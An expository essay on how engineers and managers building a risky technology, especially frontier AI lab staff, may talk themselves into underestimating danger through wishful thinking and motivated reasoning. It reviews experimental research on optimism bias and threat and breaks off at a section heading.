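# Self-reassurance and optimism bias among the builders of a risky technology

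## What does it mean to say that builders reassure themselves?

Self-reassurance means coming to believe that a danger is smaller than the evidence suggests because the belief relieves fear, guilt or inner conflict. It matters most among the builders of a risky technology, meaning the engineers, researchers, managers and executives who develop it and judge its safety from within. They usually know more about the technology than anyone else, so outsiders rely on their judgment. They also have to live with the thought that their work may do great harm. If living with that thought leads them to underestimate the danger, outsiders are poorly placed to notice.

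The idea that builders reassure themselves rests on the view that people take pleasure and pain directly from what they believe. This view goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and economists dropped it for much of the twentieth century before taking it up again. Molnar and Loewenstein's *Thoughts and Players* defines beliefs as subjective probabilities of outcomes or states of the world, which can in principle be checked against the true probabilities. On the standard economic account, beliefs only help a person choose, so the person wants them to be accurate, never turns down free information, and has no reason to guess too low more often than too high. On the older account, beliefs can also cause pain, such as anticipatory anxiety, the unease people feel now about a bad outcome that may come later. Builders can reduce this anxiety by believing the outcome is less likely, which is much easier than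 making the technology safer.

Staff at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have many occasions to reassure themselves. They judge whether a model is dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Staff also judge whether safeguards hold, such as whether users can get around the filters on a model's answers, and they decide whether to train or release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026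 and held back its largest planned run, partly because of early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

The evidence behind such judgments can be unclear. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that it had found its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

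### One engineer and one test result

Suppose an engineer has spent a year building a filter meant to stop a model from helping with weapons. Before release, testers make 200 attempts to get past it. Six succeed, and in four of those nobody can tell whether the model's answer would have helped a real attacker. The engineer then estimates the chance that the filter will fail badly after release, and arrives at a lower figure than a colleague with nothing at stake would from the same results.

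*Optimism bias* describes the direction of the engineer's error but not its cause. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, treat the psychological notion of bias separately from the statistical one. The statistical notion is more useful here. In statistics, a method of estimating is biased if its average error does not go away as cases accumulate. The engineer has an optimism bias if her estimates run low over many filters, but a single low estimate is not enough to show it.

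*Wishful thinking* refers to a cause of her belief: wanting the filter to hold makes her more confident that it does. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, use the term more narrowly, for self-deception that comes from a desire to feel better about the future. In their model, ambiguous evidence makes this self-deception easier. Here, that evidence is the four unclear answers. If the filter had blocked all 200 attempts, or none, she would have had little ambiguous evidence to interpret favorably.

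*Motivated reasoning* is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants, whatever the motive. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be reasonable, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that the goal has steered their search, which Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity." The engineer recalls that the testers knew the system better than most attackers will, but not that the attackers will have months. Both points are true, and she could have built the opposite case from the same memory. Still, she could not have believed just anything. If 150 attempts had succeeded,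 she would have had to admit that the filter does not work. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, likewise reject the saying that people simply believe what they want to.

She might be motivated by a bonus or loyalty to her team rather than a desire for comfort. Motivated reasoning can also make people more alarmed, as it might with a colleague whose budget depends on the filter being bad.

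*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with what one does. Suppose the engineer approved the release last week and thinks of herself as careful. The possibility that the filter will let a murderer through conflicts with both. She could withdraw her approval, but it is easier to decide that the four unclear answers were useless. Kunda gives a similar example from the psychologist Elliot Aronson, in which a smoker finds reasons to doubt that smoking does harm. This kind of dissonance depends on something the engineer has done or is doing, whereas even a neighbor of the lab who never worked there can be afraid of the model.

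An engineer reassures herself when she plays down the danger in her own mind and feels less fear or cognitive dissonance as a result. She usually does this through motivated reasoning. If many builders did the same, an observer would find an optimism bias among them.

The engineer can reassure herself without misreading anything. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, group the methods of self-deception into three types. In "strategic ignorance", a person avoids the source of bad news, as the engineer would if she left a follow-up test off the schedule. "Reality denial" is a failure to revise one's belief properly after bad news. In "self-signaling", people act in a way that they later read as evidence. The engineer might run the unfiltered model at home every evening and take her own ease as a sign that there is little to fear.

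Their model also implies that self-reassurance is more likely in some situations than in others. In the model, a person receives news, lives with the resulting belief for a while, and later learns the truth. Accepting bad news leads to better decisions but brings dread in the meantime. Denying it makes the wait easier but the later mistakes worse. Denial therefore benefits people most when the wait is long and being wrong does them little harm. Builders are close to this situation if their product might harm strangers years from now, but not if they expect to share in the catastrophe.

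### What it is easily mistaken for

Lying is the easiest case to distinguish from self-reassurance. An engineer who privately believes the risk is 8% but tells the board it is 4% has an accurate belief and is lying about it. Penalties for deception may deter her, but they won't affect a colleague who sincerely believes 4%. The distinction can weaken over time. Bénabou and Tirole cite the hypothesis that humans evolved the capacity for self-deception because people who believe a claim are better at convincing others of it, so an executive who starts out selling the system's safety may come to believe in it.

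An honest error does not come from wanting a particular result. For example, an engineer misreads a column and corrects the figure when somebody points it out. Such slips should sometimes overstate the danger and sometimes understate it, but some honest errors consistently favor one direction. If a filter is tested only against attacks people have already thought of, the results will understate the danger for every reader, including one who hopes the filter fails.

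A builder's confidence can also be well founded. Perhaps all six successful attempts used the same flaw, which the engineer found and repaired on Thursday. An outsider who lacks the engineer's evidence sees a low estimate from an interested party and grows suspicious. Any theory of self-reassurance has to allow that some builders are calm for good reason.

A company's staff can also have low estimates of a technology's risk because of who chooses to work there. People who think the technology is very dangerous may decline to build it, while optimists apply. The staff's average estimate would then be lower than the public's, even if nobody had changed their mind.

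Confidence that sustains effort is more similar to self-reassurance. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish the affective motive for an optimistic belief, which is that it feels better, from the functional motive, which is that it keeps people working at something hard. A founder may need to believe that the safety problem is solvable to keep working on it. Both motives lead to an estimate of the risk that is too low, but when the motive is functional, relieving the founder's anxiety would not raise the estimate.

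### When a small distortion changes a decision

A team has agreed to stop if it puts the chance of serious failure at 5% or more. The evidence supports an estimate of 8%, but the team reassures itself and arrives at 4%, so the project goes on. Nobody has broken a rule, and everyone who signed off believed the estimate.

The same degree of reassurance would often have made no difference. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* and the team's estimate is only a fraction *k* of that, or *k* × *p*. The team wrongly carries on when *p* is at least 5% but *k* × *p* is below 5%, that is, when *p* is between 5% and 5% ÷ *k*. In the example *k* is one half, so the range is from 5% up to 10%. At 20% the team would still believe 10% and stop, and at 2% it would be right to continue anyway. With a milder distortion, *k* = 0.8, the range is only 5% to 6.25%. Knowing that builders are somewhat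 optimistic is therefore not enough to tell whether their optimism changes what they do, which also depends on how large the distortion is and how close *p* is to the limit.

When underestimating the risk does change a team's decision, the harm adds up across projects. If ten separate projects each have an 8% risk of serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 57%. Teams that believe the risk is 4% per project would expect about 34%.

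Experience does little to correct optimism about risk, because one success is weak evidence that the risk was low, even though it looks like proof that the worriers were wrong. A project succeeds 92 times in 100 if its risk of failure is 8%, and 96 times in 100 if the risk is 4%, so one success favors the lower figure by a ratio of only 96 to 92. It would take about 54 successes in a row to favor it by ten to one.

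Reassurance may stop at 4%, even though zero would be more comfortable, because of Kunda's limit: the team can defend 4% to itself but could not defend zero. Another possible reason is that feelings such as dread respond only weakly to probability, as Molnar and Loewenstein report. A fall from 8% to 4% might then bring little relief in itself. The relief would come from getting below the team's own limit, because the team would no longer have a decision to agonize over. If that is right, estimates just under a limit deserve more suspicion than others.

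Real limits are seldom this precise. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people trying to make weapons. Staff who want a model to pass could lower their estimate of how much it helps or raise their threshold for what counts as significant.

### What would count as evidence

A low estimate of the risk could come from anything described above, from lying to superior knowledge. Even optimism that looks suspicious is weak evidence of its cause. Engelmann and colleagues take the case of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, who tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the test. Wishful thinking would explain this, but nobody can say whether the motive to be optimistic produced the optimism unless something outside these people's control changes that motive. The legal scholar Dan Kahan warns in Discover's *What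 is Motivated Reasoning?* that it is circular to claim people believe something because it is useful to them if its usefulness is the only evidence for the claim.

The better test is to keep the evidence the same and change what the believer has at stake. Bénabou and Tirole call the expected result "stakes-dependent beliefs", and they illustrate it with an experiment on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Pairs of people read the same case file, and were randomly assigned to argue for the plaintiff or the defendant. All of them could earn money by correctly predicting how the judge had ruled. The two sides' predictions were far apart when people learned their roles before reading the file, and much closer when they learned them afterward. Because the roles were random, neither prior opinion nor self-selection can explain the difference.

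Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, present a general test for motivated reasoning based on when people learn their stake in a conclusion. A rational learner ends with the same belief whatever the order of the information. If people reach a different conclusion when they learn their stake first, the stake has probably affected how they handled the rest of the information. The test is useful partly because it can come out negative. They found no such effect when the stake was a political party's endorsement of a ballot measure, but a clear one when participants had to argue for or against the measure.

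Checking bad news more harshly than good is another sign, but it is easier to misread because past evidence can justify the extra checking. An engineer who accepts a filter's passed test at a glance and spends three days looking for faults in a failed one seems to be protecting a belief. But if the filter had passed fifty earlier tests, a failure is more likely to be a fluke, and she ought to check it harder. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s used this argument against the whole field, saying that prior expectations could explain every result that researchers had put down to desire. *Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) still treated this as an important open question.

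Little and Nunnari describe one way around this problem. People first give a figure that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message, which may be false, that the truth is above that figure or that it is below it. Since they consider both equally likely, they should trust either message equally, but they tend to put more trust in the one they would like to be true.

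An investigator cannot assume that intelligence protects builders from self-reassurance. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the most numerate and reflective participants explained away unwelcome data more than others did. Those studies concerned politically charged subjects such as gun control, so the results may not carry over to engineering. Bénabou and Tirole also treat anger at contrary evidence as a sign that someone is protecting a belief. This is weak evidence in a workplace, because competent people also get angry at poor criticism of their work.

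Nobody randomly assigns engineers to dangerous projects, so studies of real builders have to use the closest comparison available. A researcher who joins a lab and then lowers her estimate of the danger has gained a salary, colleagues and a stake in the outcome, but she has also seen confidential test results that same week. Her change of mind would suggest self-reassurance only if outsiders who saw the same results, and had no stake in them, did not change theirs.

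## Does fearing an outcome make people think it less likely?

Psychologists have studied optimism about risk for more than forty years, but they have mostly not varied how much people feared the outcome. They asked people to estimate their own risks and compared the answers with a standard such as the average risk. Fear might explain estimates that are too low. But critics have argued since 2011 that much of the apparent optimism comes from how researchers measured it, and this is still disputed.

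### The dispute over optimism bias

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of various events with those of the average student, as *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* recounts. Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) covers 42 events, including good ones such as living past 80 and owning a home, and bad ones such as lung cancer and a heart attack before age 40. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. This looks like a mistake, because the members of a group can't, on average, have a lower risk than the group's average.

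*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011), a critique that reuses Weinstein's title, showed that unbiased people can give answers that look optimistic. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in the UK. Suppose everyone knew their own future, and researchers asked them to rate their risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that they are a little safer than average, and might circle −1. The mean is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1, or −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though nobody is wrong. The scale stops at 3, but the 6% would have to circle a number above 15 for the mean to be zero.

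Small samples make this worse because they are more likely to contain too few members of a small minority than too many. Real people don't know their future, but knowing whether they smoke and what their parents died of is enough to produce a weaker version of the same distortion.

Rare good events, such as winning a large prize, help to separate the two explanations. If people are optimistic, they should overestimate their chances of these events. If the measurement is at fault, they should look pessimistic, because most of them will correctly expect not to experience the events. Earlier studies that looked at both rare and common events had mostly found this apparent pessimism. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical distortions, and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral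 ones, the opposite of what self-reassurance would produce.

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* concludes that this criticism applies mainly to group averages of comparisons with others, the measure Weinstein used. The paper sorts the research by whether people compare themselves with others or with an absolute standard, and by whether the result concerns individuals or a group average.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, measured how people revise their estimates of risk. They asked 19 volunteers how likely each of 80 misfortunes was to happen to them, told them the average probability for someone like them, and later asked again. Someone who guessed 40% for cancer and heard that the average was 30% received good news, while someone who guessed 10% received bad news. The slope relating the size of a volunteer's error to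 the size of the later revision was 0.72 after good news and 0.33 after bad news. The volunteers remembered both kinds of figures equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, replied that a rational person can also revise unequally. They compared people's revisions with those required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of burglary is 40% and, because she has good locks, puts her own at 20%. She then learns that the average is 30%. Researchers who compare the 30% with her own 20% will record this as bad news, even though she has learned that burglary is rarer than she thought. By her estimates, the locks reduce the odds of burglary from 2 to 3 to 1 to 4, which multiplies them by 0.375. Multiplying the true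 average odds of 3 to 7 by the same factor gives about 0.16, or a probability of 14%. She should therefore lower her estimate, but if she does, the researchers will count her as ignoring bad news.

Shah and colleagues applied several methods of analysis to five experiments and found no optimistic updating, though they added that no fully robust test of it existed yet. But Garrett and Sharot had found in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014) that the bias persisted when they classified news as good or bad in other ways. In their reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, they applied Shah and colleagues' Bayesian analysis to earlier data and found that people's revisions were closer to rational after good news than after bad.

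The critics then tested events that people have no reason to hope for or fear, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three studies with 300 people in total and again found an apparent bias. Wishful thinking cannot explain a bias about neutral events, so they attributed it to the method. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) attributed it instead to the critics' version of the method. The true probabilities in that version averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which left people more room to overestimate than to underestimate. With a balanced scale and 100 new participants, Garrett and Sharot found no asymmetry in their main analysis.

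They also reanalyzed the critics' data, adding a fourth experiment that the critics had left out of their pooled results. Three of four methods then gave no statistically significant asymmetry. But the p-values were 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the asymmetry is absent. Their new data also gave different results under different methods. Two methods showed larger revisions when people learned that an event was more likely than they had thought, and another showed the reverse. The replication thus added to the "uninterpretable variability across samples and analytic techniques" that Burton and colleagues had already complained of.

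General optimism bias may be real, but it is too uncertain to justify assuming that builders underestimate the risks of their technology.

### Identifying a pattern under threat

Fear could still lower people's estimates in particular cases. Engelmann and colleagues tested this in five experiments on 1,714 people. Like the lawsuit experiment, these kept the evidence the same and varied the stakes at random.

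In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore an electrode on one wrist. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, the experimenters told them which tilt was the dangerous one. If the patch had that tilt, there was a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and if it had the other tilt, there was no shock. The participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers could earn them money, so it was in their interest to report what they saw.

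A person who wants to feel safe during those eight seconds will tend to believe she saw the harmless tilt. She will therefore be less accurate when the patch shows the dangerous tilt and more accurate when it shows the harmless one. The experimenters measured wishful thinking as the difference between the two accuracy rates, in percentage points.

The later experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks. Participants started with a sum and could lose part of it when a "loss pattern" appeared. In the second, third and fourth experiments, the pattern again led to a loss with probability one third.

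| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | More red or more blue dots | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.50, or a missed gain of £0.50 | About 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

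Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have given them 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. In all four experiments, the effect was stronger for ambiguous patterns. When the threat was a shock, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for the easiest tilts and about 8 points for the hardest.

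Fear mostly tilted people's answers in one direction and did little to reduce their overall accuracy. In the dot experiment, accuracy without a threat was almost identical to the average under threat, and in the second experiment it was only 2.7 points higher. The wishful thinking also wasn't limited to people who believed their answers controlled the losses. When asked, 81% of participants correctly said that only the pattern mattered, and they showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest.

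The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group of 300 began with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a loss pattern appeared. The other group began with nothing and gained £0.50 each time a gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the first showed wishful thinking. The second was slightly pessimistic. Some people in the second group may have been hedging, since a person who reports no gain and is right may at least collect the accuracy bonus. The pessimism nearly disappeared among people who described themselves as risk seeking, which fits this explanation. Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking had almost all used prizes, which may be why their results were so mixed.

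These results are stronger evidence that the threat of a loss distorts judgment than that anxiety causes the distortion. The group facing losses reported more anxiety than the group facing gains (3.32 against 2.88 on a five-point scale), but also much less excitement. In two of the earlier experiments, people who felt more anxious showed somewhat more wishful thinking, but the link was only marginally significant until the researchers excluded participants who had struggled with the instructions. *Anyone but Me*, a survey conducted during the pandemic, found a correlation of just 0.09 between negative automatic emotions and optimism about catching COVID-19, and it used the disputed kind of comparison with others.

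### A formula for wishful thinking, and where it fails

Engelmann and colleagues also built a model of a person who trades comfort against accuracy. Suppose she has seen a patch, and an honest reading of what she saw gives a probability *p* that it had the dangerous tilt. She can talk herself into a different belief, *b*. Three costs depend on what she chooses:

- Anxiety costs her *σqZb*. Here *Z* is how bad the shock is, *q* is the chance of a shock if the patch has the dangerous tilt, and *σ* is how much she suffers from anticipating it.
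- Inaccuracy costs her ½*M*(*p* − *b*)² in expected winnings, where *M* is the prize for an accurate answer.
- Overriding her own evidence costs her *λ*(*p* − *b*)² in mental effort. The clearer the evidence, the larger *λ* is.

She does best at the point where a further small reduction in *b* would save as much anxiety as it adds to the other two costs. That happens when *σqZ* = (*M* + 2*λ*)(*p* − *b*), so she shades her belief down by *σqZ* ÷ (*M* + 2*λ*). If the other tilt is the dangerous one, she shades it up by the same amount. Wishful thinking, *W*, is the gap between the two beliefs:

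*W* = 2*σqZ* ÷ (*M* + 2*λ*)

With the illustrative values *σ* = 0.5, *q* = 1/3, *Z* = 12, *M* = 10 and *λ* = 5, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 20, so *W* = 0.20. If what she saw supports a 70% chance that the patch tilted right, she will put that chance at 60% when the right tilt is dangerous and 80% when the left tilt is. If the patch is easier to read, so that *λ* = 15, the denominator rises to 40 and *W* falls to 0.10, and she will put the chance at 65% or 75% instead.

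The model also shows why a little self-reassurance is so tempting. In the first case, moving from 70% to 60% reduces her anxiety by 0.20, lowers her expected winnings by 0.05 and takes 0.05 in effort. The relief grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the losses grow with its square, so the relief outweighs the losses if the move is small enough. In this model, anyone who feels any dread will deceive herself at least slightly, however large the prize for accuracy.

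The prediction about ambiguity was correct, but the one about the size of the loss was not. In the formula, doubling *Z* doubles *W*. In the second experiment the loss rose fiftyfold, from £0.10 to £5, but wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 points, which could easily have been chance. This counts against the theory that anxiety drives the effect, because participants reported more anxiety about the larger loss (4.15 against 3.39 on a five-point scale). Perhaps any loss is enough to make people hope, and a larger one adds little.

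The formula also implies that larger accuracy bonuses should reduce wishful thinking. The experimenters raised the bonus by a factor of 20 to 200. People took longer to answer, and reported concentrating harder in the experiments where they were asked, but their wishful thinking did not fall in the first three experiments. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with the low bonus and 17.0 with the high bonus.

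In the fourth experiment, unlike in the others, participants could get better evidence by making an effort. They had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots, long enough to count many of them. Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Participants chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result fits the finding on ambiguity. Engelmann and colleagues suggest an alternative model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. This is close to Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

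If the alternative model is right, a lab whose risk tests are inconclusive would gain little by paying engineers more for accurate risk estimates, and would do better to pay them to run better tests.

### When threat makes people heed bad news

Other experiments seem to show the opposite effect. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues used the task from Sharot, Korn and Dolan's study, in which people revise their estimates after hearing the true averages. The researchers first told 19 participants that they would soon have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on video, before a panel of judges. They showed this group the room through a two-way mirror and gave them six difficult math problems to solve in 30 seconds. A control group of 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems.

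The control group gave more weight to good news than to bad, as in the earlier studies. The group awaiting the speech, which nobody ended up having to give, did not show this bias. They took in good news about as well as the controls did, and bad news better.

This experiment uses the disputed task, but the researchers assigned participants to groups at random. A statistical flaw in the task should therefore affect both groups alike and would not easily explain a difference between them. The threatened group started with lower estimates for some events, which could matter, but the difference in updating remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The small sample of 35 people is a greater weakness.

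The same researchers then gave the task to 28 on-duty firefighters in Colorado. The more anxious a firefighter felt, the smaller the bias toward good news (r = −0.51). The researchers did not vary the firefighters' anxiety, so it may not have been the cause. People who take warnings seriously may also be more anxious to begin with. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* likewise treats the bias as something that stress and mental illness can alter.

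Garrett and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Engelmann and colleagues if the effect of fear depends on whether people are judging the thing they fear. Garrett's participants dreaded giving a speech but were estimating their risk of things like burglary and card fraud. Believing that burglary was unlikely would not have made the speech less frightening, so fear gave them no reason to deceive themselves, and may have made them more alert in general. In Engelmann's pattern experiments, believing that the pattern had the harmless tilt relieved the fear directly. Garrett's participants also read an exact figure, while Engelmann's saw a patch for a fraction of a second, which was much easier to interpret hopefully. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, an engineer who is nervous about an upcoming performance review might read a bad test result more carefully than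 usual, while one who is frightened of the model itself would be tempted to doubt the result.

Some people also cope with fear by expecting the worst, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. This softens possible disappointment in advance and may help them prepare better. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I spend lots of time imagining what could go wrong." Participants who agreed more showed slightly less wishful thinking, although this link too was significant only after the researchers excluded those who had found the instructions difficult. Most participants showed some wishful thinking and a minority showed the reverse. These differences between people were partly stable, since a person's tendency in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their tendency in the other half. Two engineers who are equally afraid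 of the same system could therefore err in opposite directions.

### Leaving the test untaken

People who prefer hope to knowledge can also avoid learning the truth. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, put off the genetic test that can show whether they carry the gene. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In a 2013 study, Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that untested people at risk made plans, such as for retirement, as if they did not carry the gene.

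Engelmann and colleagues point out that the reluctance was strongest among people whose objective risk was low. These people had the best chance of good news, but they also had less to gain from knowing. A person at low risk who assumes she is healthy will probably be right, and her plans will probably work out. As the risk rises, that assumption is more likely to be wrong, and knowing becomes more valuable. The same reasoning suggests that builders would be most tempted to skip a frightening test while the danger still seems remote, which is also when they have the most time to act on the result.

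People who avoid the test for Huntington's disease stay uncertain, which leaves room for wishful thinking. They can also have other reasons to decline it, since the disease has no cure and for many people a positive result would bring years of dread. An engineer who leaves a safety test off the schedule usually has less of an excuse, because she can often fix the problems it reveals.

### Fear with and without a remedy

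How people deal with their fear of a danger may depend on whether they can do anything about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to frightening messages, such as warnings about smoking. They first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they pay no further attention. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both act to reduce the danger (*danger control*). The others try to reduce their fear instead (*fear control*), by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation.

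Fear control of this kind amounts to self-reassurance, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in 2013. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, and that measured behavior. A greater threat changed behavior only when people had an effective response available. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2015 that also counted changes in attitudes and intentions. They found that frightening messages worked better when the messages told people what to do, but still worked to some extent without such advice. They found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

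The difference may come partly from what each team measured, since a frightened smoker can intend to quit and then go on smoking. Neither result shows what happens to people's estimates of the danger. Someone who does nothing after a warning may have talked herself out of believing it, or may fully believe it but feel helpless. Witte's model gives good reason to suspect that helpless people reassure themselves more, but these meta-analyses do not establish this.

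The participants in the pattern experiments were helpless in this sense, since nothing they did could prevent the shock or the loss. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether wishful thinking would shrink if people could pay to avert the harm. Builders fall somewhere between the two cases. An engineer who finds a flaw in a filter can fix it. But if she thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month whatever she does, she is closer to a participant waiting for a shock.

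### From small losses to large ones

The people in these experiments had little in common with engineers at a frontier AI lab. The shock experiment used mostly students, with an average age of 21, and the other pattern experiments recruited paid volunteers online. They stood to lose at most £5 at a time and waited up to eight seconds to find out. They judged alone and endangered nobody else. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of their effect varies too much between settings to predict what would happen in any particular application.

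Making the loss fifty times larger had no clear effect on wishful thinking within the range the experimenters tested, so it would be wrong to assume that an engineer facing a catastrophe must be far more wishful than a student facing a £5 loss. The result is also evidence against the hope that people become more realistic when the stakes are serious, as is the failure of larger bonuses in the first three experiments. Any result from this range is weak evidence about losses a million times larger.

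The length of the wait could matter more. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a longer wait makes denial more attractive, but Engelmann and colleagues did not vary the wait. They did check whether the effect wore off during a session, and found no consistent pattern. With shocks, the effect was more than twice as large in the first half of the session as in the second, though that difference could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, the effect grew over the session.

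The measured distortion was also fairly small as a change in probability. In the shock experiment, people stated how sure they were, and on average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous tilt at 48.6%, when the true share was 50%. This is equivalent to multiplying the risk by 0.97. A team that is supposed to stop at a 5% risk, but underestimates risk by this much, would wrongly continue only if the true risk were between 5% and about 5.15%. The second experiment had the largest effect. If both kinds of pattern were equally common, its participants reported the threatening one about 42% of the time instead of 50%. At that factor of about 0.83, the team would wrongly continue at true risks of up to about 6%. But these probabilities were near 50%, and estimates of rare disasters might be more distorted because experience corrects them so slowly.

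An engineer may also fear for other people more than for herself. Garrett and Sharot's 2014 study found unequal updating about risks to the general population too, but people's prior beliefs were enough to explain it. The bias that Garrett and Sharot defended concerned a person's own future. However, Engelmann and colleagues cite a study of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the pandemic, in which people distorted their beliefs about the risk to others but not to themselves, perhaps to avoid feeling guilty about going. A builder who fears harming strangers has a similar motive, which the pattern experiments did not test.

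Professional training may not remove the problem. Sharot, Korn and Dolan cite studies in which financial analysts expected improbably high profits and divorce lawyers underestimated the harm of divorce. Those studies show that experts can be too optimistic, but not that fear is the cause. The firefighters are the only group in these experiments who work with a physical hazard, and they judged everyday misfortunes, not fires. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model of workers who come to believe that a dangerous job is safe, but the model is not evidence that real workers do so.

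The finding about ambiguity is the most likely to carry over, because it appeared with both shocks and money and in three visual tasks. An engineer deciding whether four unclear answers from a model would have helped an attacker is in much the same position as a participant looking at a barely tilted patch, although the engineer can usually ask for another test.

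## What do people who work with a hazard come to believe about it?

People who work with a hazard for years have more to lose than laboratory volunteers, and more time to get used to the danger. *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (Akerlof and Dickens, 1982) describes how such workers might come to feel safe. Its model makes three assumptions. The first is that beliefs can be unpleasant in themselves, as when a worker thinks his job may injure him. The second is that people have some choice over what they believe, because they can choose which information to seek and which to ignore. The third is that beliefs tend to last, so a worker can't simply drop one when it starts to harm him.

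### Why a worker might refuse a mask worth buying

Suppose a man takes a job at a chemical plant for two years because it pays more than a safe job. (The numbers here are invented.) Each year he has a 1% chance of an injury that would cost him the equivalent of $100,000, so the risk costs him $1,000 a year on average. In the first year he can do nothing about it. In the second year, a shop starts selling a $400 mask that removes the danger. The mask is a bargain, but he will buy it only if he thinks the risk is at least 0.4%, since 0.4% of $100,000 is $400.

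He also has to live with his fear during the first year. If he believes the true figure of 1%, the fear is as bad for him as losing $2,000. If he believes a lower figure, the fear shrinks in proportion. The table leaves out the first-year risk of injury, which is the same whatever he believes.

| Yearly risk he believes in | Fear in year 1 | Price of mask | Average injury cost in year 2 | Total |
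|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $2,000 | $400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 0.4% | $800 | $400 | $0 | $1,200 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worker does best by believing that the job is perfectly safe, even though he then refuses a mask worth $600 more to him than its price. If fear of the true risk cost him only $1,000, he would instead choose to believe that the risk was lower than it is, but high enough to make the mask worth buying. That belief would cost him $800 in total.

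In the model, workers foresee all this when they take the job, and they demand extra pay for it. The man in the example would want at least $2,000 extra over the two years, half of it for the first-year risk. If a law made everyone at the plant wear a mask, he could believe the job was safe and still be protected. He would still pay $400 for the mask but would accept $1,400 extra instead of $2,000. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a safety law can make some people better off and nobody worse off, even if the workers understood the danger at the start.

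### Do workers in dangerous jobs deny the danger?

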